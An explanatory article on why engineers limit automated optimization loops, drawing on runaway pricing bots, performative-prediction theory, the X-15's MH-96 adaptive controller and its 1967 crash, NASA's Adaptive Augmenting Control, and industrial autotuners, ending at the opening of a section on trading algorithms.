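# When engineers deliberately limit automated optimization in deployed systems

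## What is an automated optimization loop, and what does limiting it do?

An automated optimization loop is a system that measures its own results and changes its own settings or model to improve them, without a person approving each change. Many ordinary products contain such loops. Some autopilots adjust their own control parameters in flight, some databases add indexes (lookup structures that speed up searches) when queries get slow, and shopping and video sites refit their recommendation models on the latest clicks. A limit is any deliberate restriction on such a loop. Engineers have slowed loops down, restricted what they could change, required approval for their changes, and sometimes switched them off, usually with some loss of performance. AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, have begun to limit their own training and research, and the experience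 of older industries can help in judging those limits.

### The parts of a loop

Amazon's *Automate pricing*, a free tool for merchants who sell on its site, has all the parts of an automated optimization loop. The merchant picks an *objective*, such as selling more units without dropping below a certain margin. The tool's *measurement* is the product's sales over a set period or competitors' prices. A rule then computes a new price, which is the *update*. The *release* happens when the new price goes live, usually less than 15 minutes later, without anyone reviewing it first. The next measurement then includes customers' response to the new price.

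Strictly, only a rule that uses sales data fits the definition, because a rule that follows a competitor's price doesn't measure the merchant's own results. But if the competitor also runs a program, the two programs can form a loop. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen found two new copies of an out-of-print textbook, *The Making of a Fly*, on sale at Amazon for well over a million dollars each. His account, *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), in the AI Incident Database, traces the prices to two sellers' programs. Once a day, one program set its price at 0.9983 times the other seller's. A few hours later, the other program set its price at 1.270589 times the first. The product of the two factors is about 1.268, so both prices rose by about 27% a day and doubled roughly every three days. At that rate, a $135 book takes about 51 days to reach $23.7 million, where the price peaked.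 The day after the peak, the first seller's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because a person had noticed, and the second program followed it down to $134.97. Each rule was harmless alone, and Eisen concluded that neither program had a sanity check on the prices it produced.

### Kinds of limit

The sellers could have used several limits, including a sanity check on price. These limits act on different parts of the loop.

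| Limit | Acts on | In the pricing program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changed objective | Objective | The merchant has the program pursue profit over a quarter instead of today's sales |
| Freeze | Update | The program stops changing prices, and the shop goes on selling at the last ones |
| Rate limit | Update or release | The program may change a price once a day, or by 2% a day |
| Bounded authority | Update | The program may not leave a range around a price the merchant approved |
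| Release gate | Release | A new price must pass a test, or get the merchant's approval, before it goes live |
| Kill switch | The system's actions | The merchant takes the listing down at once |

Amazon's tool includes two of these. The merchant sets a minimum price and, optionally, a maximum, and can pause the rules at any time.

A freeze, which people often confuse with a kill switch, keeps whatever setting the loop last reached. Freezing the fly book's price on the day it peaked would have left the book on sale at $23.7 million. To help in a runaway, a freeze has to come with a return to an earlier, approved value. A kill switch avoids the bad price but also stops sales. If a person must approve every change, the loop no longer meets the definition and becomes a tool that makes suggestions, so a release gate that leaves a loop in place has to let most changes through without approval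 and stop only some.

Limits in use are often less tidy than the table. Norwegian grocers change the prices on their digital shelf labels up to 100 times a day, according to the McCombs School of Business' *Welcome to the Grocery Store Where Prices Change 100 Times a Day*. New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) reported that one supermarket there only lowers prices while the shop is open and makes all increases overnight. This one-directional rate limit protects shoppers from paying more at the till than the price they saw on the shelf, but it doesn't limit how high the price can go overnight.

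### "Voluntary" and "held"

A limit is voluntary if the organization chose it when no specific law or order required it. Few limits are entirely free of outside pressure. Matt Pavich of Revionics, the company that designed the Norwegian supermarket's pricing software, told the radio program that customers will leave a shop that raises prices fast and clumsily. That pressure is milder than a regulator's warning, which is milder than a lawsuit. It seems better to treat "voluntary" as a matter of degree and to state the pressure in each case. A limit is also likely to last longer if customers would punish the shop for dropping it than if the shop adopted it purely on principle.

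Judging whether a limit held means asking whether the organization applied it as announced, whether it worked when tested, and whether it stayed in place when it hurt the organization's results. The answers can differ. A merchant might announce a price ceiling but forget to enter it for half the stock. The merchant might enter it for every product, only for it to fail when needed because the software reads it in the wrong currency. Or the ceiling could work for years, until competitors' prices soar one December and the merchant quietly removes it because it is costing the merchant money.

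Each answer also needs a different kind of evidence. Configuration records or an outside inspection can establish whether a limit was in force. Only an incident or a realistic drill can show that it works. Showing that it will last requires a period when keeping it meant a significant sacrifice, and many limits have never been through one. Ten years without changes is little evidence that a limit will last if nobody had to give anything up to keep it.

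### A worked example

The limit a loop needs depends on how people react to its output. A model that outputs a single number θ is enough to show this. Suppose the data collected while the model is in use average a + eθ, where a is the average without any reaction and e is the strength of people's reaction. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, uses the same equation for a video site that predicts watch time. The site gives more prominence to videos with high predictions, which raises their watch time, so e is positive. Traffic forecasts can have a negative e, because drivers jam the road the forecast recommends.

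Retraining means fitting the model again on the newer data. Full retraining sets the new value equal to the new average:

θ′ = a + eθ

Partial retraining moves only a fraction g of the way there:

θ′ = θ + g(a + eθ − θ)

Retraining changes nothing at the fixed point θ* = a/(1 − e). Since a = (1 − e)θ*, the expression in brackets equals −(1 − e)(θ − θ*), and it follows that

θ′ − θ* = [1 − g(1 − e)] × (θ − θ*)

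So each round multiplies the distance from the fixed point by 1 − g(1 − e). If that multiplier is between −1 and 1, θ converges to the fixed point. If it is negative, θ jumps to the other side of the fixed point each round. The cases below use a = 10 and start at θ = 5.

| e | g | Multiplier | First values of θ | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1.5 | 1 | −1.5 | 5, 2.5, 6.25, 0.625 | Ever wider swings around 4 |
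| −1.5 | 0.8 | −1 | 5, 3, 5, 3 | The same swing forever |
| −1.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 5, 3.75, 4.06, 3.98 | Settles at 4 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 5, 12.5, 16.25, 18.13 | Settles at 20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5, 8.75, 11.56, 13.67 | Settles at 20, more slowly |
| 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 | 5, 16, 29.2, 45.04 | Runs away |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 5, 10.5, 16.55, 23.21 | Runs away more slowly |

With e = −1.5, people react against the prediction so strongly that each full correction overshoots. An adaptive controller (one that changes its own parameters while it operates) can similarly overcorrect until it shakes the machine it steers. The prediction settles with any g below 0.8, and g = 0.4 happens to reach 4 in a single step.

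When e = 1.2, no positive g stops θ from growing, because 1 − e is negative and the multiplier stays above 1. θ passes 100 in 6 rounds with full retraining, 11 with g = 0.5 and 51 with g = 0.1. The delay helps only if somebody is watching and will use the extra time. The two booksellers' prices grew in the same way, with a = 0 and e of about 1.268. If both programs had repriced once a week, the book would have reached $23.7 million in about a year.

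In the rows with e = 0.5, the feedback is positive but full retraining still settles, so a rate limit only delays the same result. House prices may be a real example. *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?* examined the Zestimate, Zillow's online estimate of a home's value. Listing and selling outcomes responded significantly to the estimate, and Zillow quickly updated the estimate after a listing or sale. Disturbances to the market still died out in the study's simulation.

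One practical warning about rate limits comes out of the same equation. Taking smaller steps and taking steps less often are different things. If the site in the e = −1.5 case retrains fully every month instead of every day, each retraining still multiplies the distance by −1.5, and the swings grow just as large on a longer calendar. (Waiting can help where people need time to react and early data would mislead, which the example leaves out.)

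### Bounds, penalties and cleaner data

A bound stops a runaway loop. If θ is capped at 50 in the e = 1.2 case, the model climbs to 50 and stays there. But the data then average 10 + 1.2 × 50 = 70, so the model is wrong by 20 in every round, and the climb resumes if anyone lifts the cap. A bound works poorly for the overshooting loop. If e = −1.5 and θ is kept between 2 and 6, θ ends up alternating between 2 and 6 indefinitely under full retraining.

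Changing the objective also works in both cases, but it moves the fixed point, which partial retraining leaves in place. Hardt adds a penalty δθ² to the squared error that retraining minimizes, to discourage large predictions. The update becomes θ′ = (a + eθ)/(1 + δ), and with positive feedback it settles whenever δ is larger than e − 1. With e = 1.2 and δ = 1, a model that starts at 5 moves to 8, then 9.8, then 10.88, and eventually settles at 12.5. The data then average 25, so the model predicts half the true figure. Hardt argues that this is acceptable for a site that only needs to rank videos, because the order stays correct even though the predicted values are wrong. His equations support that as long as people react about equally strongly to every item, and he notes that the fixed point can otherwise distort the comparison. *Optimal Regularization for Performative Learning* (2025) recommends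 penalties because the operator doesn't need a precise estimate of how people react and the extra computation is small.

Operators can also change what the system measures, which none of the limits in the table does. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) studies data that mix a component shaped by the model with one it cannot influence. If the second component makes up a share α of the data, the strength of the feedback is multiplied by 1 − α. With e = 1.2, a share of one quarter reduces the effective feedback to 0.9, and full retraining settles. A site could create such a share by showing some users a page the model does not influence. However, in the paper's simulation with credit data on 30,000 people, a larger unaffected share helped only when that component stayed fixed, and hurt when it changed at random from round to round.

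Hardt applies similar arithmetic to language models that train partly on text written by earlier models. If a fraction λ of each new training set is model-written and the rest is fresh, good-quality text, each round of training multiplies the model's distance from the fresh text by λ. Even if only a tenth of the text is fresh, the gap shrinks by 10% each round and eventually closes. The calculation assumes unlimited data and perfect fitting, which real training doesn't have.

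Retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one also damps a loop. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) proved in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that this kind of retraining converges for a broader class of problems than retraining on the latest round alone. In the e = −1.5 example, pooling just the last two rounds makes the swings shrink by about 13% a round instead of growing by 50%.

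An operator needs to know e at least roughly to choose among these remedies, and Hardt shows that it can be estimated from three successive models. In the runaway case, full retraining takes θ from 5 to 16 to 29.2. The changes are 11 and 13.2, and their ratio gives e = 1.2. The method fails if the outside world or people's reactions shift between rounds, as they probably do in a live market.

### Performative prediction

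Computer scientists call a prediction *performative* if it changes the thing it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general condition under which repeated retraining settles, for models with any number of parameters. The condition depends on the sensitivity ε, which is the most that the data can shift when the model changes by one unit, and on two properties of the loss, the measure of error that training minimizes. γ is a minimum on how sharply the loss curves, and β is a maximum on how fast its slope changes as the model or the data change. Each full retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If ε < γ/β, this factor is below 1, so retraining converges to a single stable model, which further retraining leaves unchanged. For squared error, β and γ are equal and ε is the size of e, so the condition is that e lies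 between −1 and 1, which matches the example for g = 1.

The condition is tight, since Perdomo and colleagues constructed cases in which retraining fails when one assumption is dropped. In one case, every outcome is 0 if θ is at least ½ and 1 otherwise, so retraining switches θ between 1 and 0 forever and no stable model exists.

Because ε measures only the size of the reaction, the theorem does not distinguish e = −1.5 from e = 1.2. An operator can learn from it that the loop may need a limit, but not which one. The paper's guarantee covers a narrower range for small steps than for full retraining (ε below γ/(β + γ) as the steps shrink to nothing), and the paper leaves open whether small steps need this tighter bound. In the one-number example they don't, since small enough steps settle for every e below 1. The paper's own experiment supports the same conclusion. It simulated a bank that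 retrains a credit model while loan applicants adjust three of their ten recorded features to look safer. Every value of ε tested was outside the guaranteed range, yet small-step retraining still converged when the reaction was weak. It diverged when the reaction was strong. The applicants' reaction was a formula, so the experiment tests the mathematics but provides little evidence about real borrowers.

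How often does the weak-reaction condition hold in practice? Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, argue that it fails wherever people act on a cutoff. Schools in Wisconsin give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a line, and actual graduation rates jump at that line, so a tiny change in the model can have a large effect on a student. Past the threshold the mathematics gets unpleasant. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that finding a single stable model is then PPAD-hard, which means that an efficient method would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody has one. (The difficulty comes from many parameters interacting. With one number, θ* = a/(1 − e) takes a line.)

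Farina and Perdomo found a way around this. The operator keeps the successive models that an ordinary learning algorithm produces and picks one at random for each prediction. If the algorithm's average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight, the mixture is stable, however people react. But this method required deploying many models along the way. A large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year, as they note in a sequel, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026). The number of deployments their newer method needs grows with the number of parameters times the logarithm of the precision wanted. A strict rate limit on releases is therefore compatible with a stable loop, at least for small models. A model with billions of parameters would need an impractical number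 of deployments. The proof also assumes a loss with a single valley and a bounded set of allowed settings, so the method already includes bounded authority.

A loop can also converge to a bad model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a problem in which the only stable model is the worst possible one. This happens when ε is between half of γ/β and γ/β, a range in which retraining reliably converges. Perdomo and colleagues had shown that stable and best models lie close together if the model's effect on the data is weak enough and the loss doesn't change too steeply with the data. Outside those conditions, an operator who has stabilized a loop still has to check whether the resulting model is good. This also applies to learned ranking, where clicks on yesterday's ranking train today's.

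### What limits cost

Limiting a model's updates leaves it further behind when the outside world changes. If e = 0.5 and a rises by 1 each round, the fixed point rises by 2 each round. Full retraining trails it by 4 and half-steps trail it by 8, while a frozen model falls another 2 behind every round. Slowing a loop also makes its early mistakes last longer. In Hardt's example, a click is 90% due to the display ranking and 10% due to the item's quality, and retraining does eventually find the quality. By his formula, about 35% of the initial error remains after ten full retrainings, compared with about 60% after ten half-steps.

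Measurements from live systems also show a loss, and its size depends on which part of the system is frozen. *Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking* (2026) reports that a search-advertising model six months out of date lost 3.40 points of its gain, while the stored summaries of each user's history lost quality only slowly. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (2025) reports that, on data from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, recommendation accuracy declined between updates and recovered sharply after each one. Sending out a tenth of that model's parameters could take longer than the ten minutes between updates, so some of the slowness in such systems comes from engineering constraints rather than policy.

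Operators can decide when to retrain a model by comparing the cost of retraining with the cost of staleness. A 2024 formulation by Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, which *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) summarizes and compares with its own, adds one of these costs to a running total each period. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) supplies rough figures. Four engineer-hours at $150, plus an allowance for the risk of a bad release, come to about $1,000 per retraining. If stale forecasts lose $500 a day, retraining is worthwhile when the model would otherwise stay stale for more than two days. The risk allowance is based on past failures, so it will be too low for a kind of failure that hasn't happened yet. Including a one-in-a-hundred chance of a $100,000 mistake would raise the cost of each retraining to $2,000 and the break-even point to four days.

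## Why did aircraft and process engineers restrain self-adjusting controllers?

Aircraft designers began building self-adjusting controllers in the 1950s, because new aircraft flew in such different conditions that no single setting suited them all. The most important setting was the *gain*, the strength of the controller's reaction to an error. With a gain of 0.4, the controller moves the tail surfaces by 0.4 degrees when the nose swings one degree per second too fast. In thin air the tail has little to push against, so the gain has to be high. In dense air at high speed, the same gain makes the controller overcorrect, as in the e = −1.5 example.

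### The X-15 and its MH-96 controller

The X-15 was a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968. A B-52 bomber released it at 45,000 feet, and it could then climb above nearly all the atmosphere and return in about 12 minutes. Two of the three X-15s used fixed gains, while the third carried the MH-96, an adaptive controller from Minneapolis-Honeywell that set its own gain.

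NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes the principle. The MH-96 raised the gain until the control loop began to oscillate slightly, on the verge of instability, and tried to stay there. Engineers call the gain at that point the critical gain. A filter picked out motion near the frequency at which the loop would go unstable, a circuit measured the size A of that motion, and motors adjusted the gain according to the difference

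y = A − A₀

where A₀ was the largest oscillation the designers would accept. When y was negative the gain went up, and when y was positive it came down. The aircraft therefore responded about as briskly as it safely could, and nobody had to work out the right gain for every speed and altitude in advance.

The controller had a good record. In 65 flights, only two lasting failures affected its performance, and the pilot noticed just one. Pilots rated the handling about the same as with fixed gains in most phases of flight, and better in very thin air and on re-entry. One pilot wrote that it left him time for sightseeing, but others never quite trusted a system with so much authority over the aircraft.

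The MH-96's weakness was that it measured an oscillation, which is only an indirect sign of whether the aircraft is under control. Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, report that turbulence, vibration, electrical noise and quick stick movements all contain some motion in the filter's band, so the MH-96 cut the gain as if it were too high. Large signals could saturate the electronics and hide the small oscillation, and then the gain rose past the critical value. On two flights the tail surfaces moved back and forth as fast as their actuators allowed, and the aircraft was briefly uncontrollable in roll.

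The MH-96's gain had a fixed minimum and maximum, and the pilot could lower the gain by hand or disengage the controller. But the maximum had to be high enough for flight in a near-vacuum, which made it far too high for dense air. The fixed limits therefore offered little protection during descent, when the aircraft needed it most.

The designers also used the gain to control the small rockets that steer the aircraft above the atmosphere, where the tail has no effect. Because a high gain normally meant thin air, the MH-96 switched the rockets on when its average gain rose above 90% and off when it fell below 60%. In simulator tests before the first flight, a sharp pull on the stick at high altitude lowered the gain enough to switch the rockets off for a moment. The engineers added a filter for stick movements and made the switching logic tolerate brief dips, but they had not planned for electrical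 noise that lasted for minutes.

### The flight of 15 November 1967

Major Michael Adams flew the third X-15 that morning on a planned climb to 250,000 feet, with a full schedule of experiments. The times below come from *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr.

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 10:30:07 | The X-15 drops from the B-52 with all systems normal |
| 10:31:07 | Arcing in an experiment's motor begins to disturb the electrical system |
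| 10:31:40 | Adams rocks the wings for an experiment, and the aircraft starts a slow drift to the right |
| 10:32:28 | Adams reports that the pitch and roll dampers have dropped out |
| 10:33:05 | He switches to the left-hand stick, which fires the steering rockets directly |
| 10:33:53 | The electrical disturbance ends |
| 10:34:01 | Adams reports a spin |
| 10:34:30 | The aircraft comes out of the spin into a steep inverted dive |
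| 10:34:37 | The MH-96 begins driving the tail back and forth at full speed |
| 10:34:54 | The aircraft starts to break up |

An article from NASA's Engineering and Safety Center traces the accident's first fault to an off-the-shelf motor in a wing-tip probe, which was unrelated to the controller's adaptation. The probe had flown on an X-15 before without trouble, but at lower altitudes, and nobody had tested it for thin air. At about 90,000 feet, a high-voltage part in the motor began to arc. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, found that electrical power, flight control and instruments all failed in ways that affected the pilot's decisions, so even a perfect controller would have left Adams with a serious emergency.

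The MH-96 made it worse in two places. While the arcing lasted, electrical noise repeatedly drove the gain down, which switched off the steering rockets for most of the flight above the atmosphere. Adams had no indicator showing that they were off. In Thompson and Welsh's reconstruction, the rockets happened to come back on just before each planned manoeuvre, so the aircraft responded to the stick and seemed to be working normally. When he changed to the left-hand stick, he apparently misread an attitude display that had two modes, and steered further off course. Working automatic rockets would have resisted that turn. The aircraft was flying sideways as it came down through 240,000 feet, and it went into a spin at about Mach 5.

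The MH-96 contributed to the accident a second time after the spin. Adams's large stick movements and the fast rotation had hidden the small oscillation that the MH-96 monitored, so all its gains had risen to the maximum. The aircraft came out of the spin at about 120,000 feet and fell into thickening air. The gains should have dropped quickly there, but they stayed high, and the tail surfaces swung back and forth through 20 degrees at their top speed of 26 degrees per second. Since the same surfaces controlled roll, Adams lost control of both pitch and roll. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds after this larger oscillation began, and he was killed.

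Barshi and colleagues conclude that the MH-96 controller induced the oscillation that destroyed the aircraft. They also think that disengaging the controller would probably have prevented the oscillation, and that the flight could very likely have been recovered if ground control had called it off at the first clear signs of malfunction. Procedure required Adams to disengage the controller when he changed sticks, but the evidence indicates that he forgot under an extreme workload. This safeguard depended on an overloaded pilot remembering it, with nothing in the cockpit to remind him. Thompson and Welsh point to other causes, including the shared tail surfaces, but write that the adaptive feature "cannot be absolved", because it was supposed to cope with such practical compromises.

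*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the crash as the only loss of crew on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. The lack of other losses may be due as much to how few crews have flown with these systems as to how safe the systems are.

Thompson and Welsh advised designers to make sure that an adaptive system had distinct advantages over a simpler one before accepting the extra complexity. The other two X-15s had handled satisfactorily beyond Mach 6 with fixed gains, and if one gain wasn't enough, engineers could store several and switch between them. Aircraft designers could follow this advice by leaving out the adaptive loop instead of limiting it.

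### Why adaptation can destabilize a machine

In the 1980s, control theorists found that the difficulty behind the X-15's problems was more general than one badly placed filter and one shared tail. A designer works from a model of the machine, and every model leaves something out, such as the delay in an actuator or the bending of a long fuselage. Engineers call these omissions *unmodeled dynamics*. They are often harmless at moderate gain, but an adaptive controller may raise the gain above that level.

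The best-known demonstration is a counterexample that Charles Rohrs and his colleagues published in the early 1980s. The designer believes that the process behaves like 2/(s + 1), in the notation engineers use for such responses. In plain terms, the output settles at twice the input, with a lag of about a second. With that model, feedback of any positive gain k is stable. The real process has an additional fast response, 229/(s² + 30s + 229), which settles within a fraction of a second and is hard to notice in ordinary operation. With feedback, the behaviour of the whole now depends on the polynomial

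s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 + 458k

and a standard test says that it is stable only if 31 × 259 is greater than 229 + 458k, which means k below about 17. The designer has no idea that this ceiling exists.

Now let the controller adapt. When the target is zero, the usual rule of that period reduces to

dk/dt = γy²

where y is the measured output and γ sets the speed of adaptation. The rule makes sense if y is a real error, since more error calls for more gain. But y² is never negative, so k can only go up. Any sensor noise keeps y slightly away from zero, and k creeps upward even though the process is perfectly well controlled. This is *parameter drift*. Suppose that k starts at 5, γ is 10, and noise keeps the average of y² at 0.01. Then k rises by 0.1 a second and passes 17 after two minutes. (In reality the last part would go faster, because the loop amplifies some noise as it nears instability.)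 An engineer who watched only the output would see nothing wrong for most of that time.

Rohrs and his colleagues showed in simulation that a small, fast disturbance could cause this kind of failure in the adaptive controllers then popular, even though those controllers came with stability proofs that were correct for the model. Karl Johan Åström, a Swedish control theorist, replied that the test signals carried too little useful information about the process, and that a careful engineer would supply better ones. This is a fair point about the example, but a machine in service often runs steadily for long periods, and its signals then also carry too little information.

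Theorists developed three standard remedies, and the same numbers show what each can do.

A *dead zone* stops adaptation while the error is small. Steady noise with an average square of 0.01 has peaks of about 0.14, so a threshold of 0.15 stops the drift. However, the controller also does not adapt to real errors below 0.15, and noise larger than expected restarts the drift.

*Leakage* pulls the gain back toward a chosen value. With dk/dt = γy² − 0.02(k − 5), the gain climbs from 5 and settles at 10. But if the noise doubles, γy² averages 0.4 and the gain settles at 25, past the ceiling. Leakage also pulls the gain away from a higher value that the machine may need.

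A *parameter bound* is the simplest form of bounded authority. If it caps k at 10, for example, noise cannot push k to 17. But someone has to know a safe range beforehand, and that range has to stay safe when the machine or its surroundings change. The MH-96's maximum did not meet the second condition.

Later theory might have helped Adams. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the aircraft with the MH-96 and represented the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one of the two tail surfaces. The simulated aircraft drifted off its heading, spun and crashed. It completed the flight when they replaced the MH-96 with a newer kind of adaptive controller, which adds a correction to a conventional fixed design for each flight condition and does not adapt to errors that arise only because an actuator has reached its limit.

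Dydek and colleagues infer that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with a modern design, but the simulation doesn't support so strong a claim. Its only control inputs were the engine, the tail and the rudder, so it left out the steering rockets that the MH-96 kept switching off. It also didn't reproduce Adams's recovery from the spin. It does support the narrower but useful claim that an adaptive controller can cope with a damaged tail if its designers allow for saturation. A later paper, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010), describes how lessons of this kind moved the field from pursuing performance toward proving stability.

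### NASA's Adaptive Augmenting Control

NASA returned to adaptation for its Space Launch System (SLS), the rocket of the Artemis moon programme. Fixed controllers had also failed. In 1995 a Conestoga rocket went out of control after its designers got the frequency of a bending motion wrong. The controller and the bending reinforced each other until the steering had used up its hydraulic fluid. In 1998 a modelling error led to the loss of the first Delta III, which also ran out of hydraulic fluid. VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues (2023), in *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control*, list both among the losses that an adaptive feature might have prevented. They helped design the feature, so they are probably somewhat optimistic, but rejecting adaptation entirely would also have carried risk.

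Their answer, Adaptive Augmenting Control (AAC), sits on top of a conventional controller whose gains engineers work out before launch for each stage of the flight. AAC can only multiply that controller's main command by a factor k. In a simplified form of the design that flew, k follows

(1/c) dk/dt = E − S − (k − 1)

where c sets the speed. E grows when the rocket responds more sluggishly than a reference model predicts, and S grows when the steering command contains fast oscillations, which might come from bending or from sloshing fuel. The last term is leakage, and it pulls k back toward 1.

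Setting the right-hand side to zero gives k = 1 + E − S. If a sluggish response makes E equal to 0.4 and there is no oscillation, k settles at 1.4. Once the error disappears, k returns to 1 and the conventional controller acts alone again. With c at 0.5 per second, a value chosen only for illustration, k would fall to 1.05 after about four seconds. If E were 1.5, k would rise toward 2.5, but the bound would stop it at 2.0.

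The S term is based directly on the X-15's controller, the MH-96, which, like other controllers of the early 1960s, watched for a telltale oscillation. AAC's designers kept that idea but changed the response when no oscillation is detected. The MH-96 raised the gain in that case, so a hidden oscillation or a broken measurement could push the gain toward the dangerous end of its range. AAC instead returns the gain to a value that engineers approved before launch, provided it also detects no error.

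The team's guiding rule was "do no harm", which meant that AAC must not make a healthy rocket worse. The early limits of 0.5 and 2.0 on k follow from this rule. Rocket engineers normally require a *gain margin* of 6 decibels in each direction, meaning that the gain could double or halve before the rocket became unstable. If AAC can do no more than double or halve the command, even a badly wrong adjustment should leave a healthy rocket controllable. Because k multiplies a gain that already changes with the stage of flight, the bound changes too, unlike the MH-96's fixed maximum. The designers also kept the option of turning AAC off or removing it. Turning it off restores the conventional controller, whereas freezing it could preserve a bad setting.

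The 6-decibel argument is incomplete because it treats k as constant, whereas AAC changes k in flight, as VanZwieten, Hannan and Wall (2017) point out in *Evaluating the Stability of NASA's Space Launch System with Adaptive Augmenting Control*. They therefore also calculated how much a gain could vary over time before a healthy rocket became unstable. Engineers also need the same margin to cover errors in their model of the rocket, which is why they require it in the first place.

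AAC was also hard to test, because the conventional controller handled the usual range of simulated winds and modelling errors so well that AAC hardly did anything. Engineers could use those simulations to show that AAC was harmless, but not that it would help. In 2013 NASA therefore put the rocket's control software on an F/A-18 jet, which imitated the sluggish response of the much larger SLS, and flew 95 rocket-like trajectories, some ordinary and some with severe faults. In a further test, AAC suppressed a structural vibration that engineers had deliberately made unstable. In detailed simulations of the rocket itself, AAC added an average of about 5 decibels of gain margin, a factor of 1.78. A rocket that could tolerate twice its normal gain without AAC could therefore tolerate about 3.6 times its normal gain with it.

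AAC first flew on a rocket on 16 November 2022, on the uncrewed Artemis I mission. The multiplier stayed within 10% of 1 for most of the ascent. It moved further only in yaw, between 110 and 130 seconds after liftoff, when the two boosters were burning out unevenly, and it still stayed within the range that simulations had predicted. VanZwieten and colleagues also report more activity in roll than expected, probably because of friction in the engine bearings. The flight is good evidence that AAC changes little when a rocket is working normally. It provides almost no evidence about AAC's ability to rescue a failing rocket, or about the bounds, because the multiplier never came near them.

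Artemis II launched four astronauts on 1 April 2026. In an early assessment, NASA (2026) reports that the rocket performed well and placed the Orion spacecraft accurately, but doesn't mention AAC. A good ascent alone can't establish whether AAC was active, so the flight provides no firm evidence about it.

AAC does well on the first of the three tests of whether a limit held and fairly well on the second, but the third remains open. NASA chose these limits itself because it had to be able to trust the software with a crew, and nothing suggests that a mission has ever had to give anything up to keep them.

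### Tuning on demand in process plants

Most control loops in refineries, paper mills and chemical plants use a PID controller, the standard simple controller. It adds up its reactions to the present error, the error accumulated so far, and how fast the error is changing. Someone has to choose the strength of each reaction. Poor choices waste energy and material, so there was a market for controllers that tuned themselves.

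The version that spread works only when someone asks for it. Åström and his colleague Tore Hägglund published the best-known method in 1984. An operator presses a button, and the controller temporarily becomes a simple switch that pushes the process up by a fixed amount d when the output is too low and down by d when it is too high. Most processes respond with a small, steady oscillation. If its size is a, the critical gain is approximately

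4d/(πa)

On Rohrs's process, a switch with d = 1 would produce swings of about 0.075, and the formula gives a critical gain of 17, above which the loop becomes unstable. A rule from the 1940s then sets the main gain of a PID controller at 60% of the critical value, or about 10. The switch is removed from the loop, and the controller keeps its new settings until someone requests another tuning.

The MH-96 and this autotuner both find the gain at which a loop starts to oscillate. The MH-96 was designed to stay at that gain for the whole flight, whereas the autotuner makes the loop oscillate for only a few cycles, while an operator watches, and then sets the gain well below that point. The settings then stay fixed until a person starts another tuning run, so the autotuner is closer to a tool than to an automated optimization loop.

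Tuning a controller with an on-demand test suits a plant because the test creates its own oscillation, which provides informative data. A continuous adapter on a tank that stays at one temperature for a week adjusts mostly to noise. An operator can also choose a calm moment for the test and reject a strange result. A sticking valve is a common cause of oscillation, and a continuous adapter may respond by lowering the gain, which hides a fault that needs a mechanic. Where conditions vary in a known way, engineers can tune at several operating points and store the results, much as Thompson and Welsh had suggested for aircraft.

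Controllers that adapted continuously did reach the market, but with limits. Foxboro's EXACT controller, also from 1984, retuned itself after disturbances. It ignored errors within a preset noise band, or dead zone, and kept its settings within a preset multiple of their starting values.

### Restraint or cost?

The industry committee of IFAC, the International Federation of Automatic Control, later asked how much impact different control methods had had in industry. In the results published in 2020, 18% of respondents rated the impact of adaptive control as high and 38% as low or none, while 91% rated the impact of PID control as high. Adaptive controllers are expensive and complicated, and simple ones usually do the job, which probably explains the difference better than engineers having learned to hold self-adjusting systems back.

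The same survey allows a rough comparison of the two readings. Model predictive control, which repeatedly calculates the best next moves from a model of the plant, is also complicated and costly, yet 62% of respondents rated its impact as high. So complexity doesn't keep a method out if the plant earns enough from it. Only 26% of respondents gave robust control a high rating, and only 21% gave one to nonlinear control. Neither method needs to change its own settings in operation, so fear of runaway adaptation can't explain their low ratings. Adaptive control looks like one of several advanced methods that most plants found they could do without.

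The survey is limited evidence because it collected opinions about impact without asking for reasons, and respondents may well have credited autotuners to PID control, since customers find them in PID controllers. Still, cost and modest benefit seem to explain most of the low use of self-adjusting controllers. The X-15 also supports this explanation, because pilots rated the fixed-gain and self-adjusting aircraft similarly in most phases of flight.

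Restraint is clearer in the adaptive systems that engineers did build. They gave up some possible performance for safety when they included bounds and leakage in AAC and a noise band in the EXACT. Cost and caution are also harder to separate than the rival readings suggest. AAC's initial design took about two years, followed by a year of flight tests, two years of intensive verification, and about six more years of checks alongside the rest of the rocket. Much of the expense came from having to show that a controller that changes itself would not do harm, and a fixed controller would have needed less verification.

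## Which limits do trading firms put on their algorithms, and do they hold under competition?

Trading firms compete for the same trades using programs that send orders to exchanges far faster than a person can follow. A firm that runs a safety check lasting a few millionths of a second can lose a trade to a rival that skips it. NASA had no such rival when it put limits on the SLS rocket's controller, so trading gives better evidence about whether engineers keep a limit that puts them at a disadvantage.

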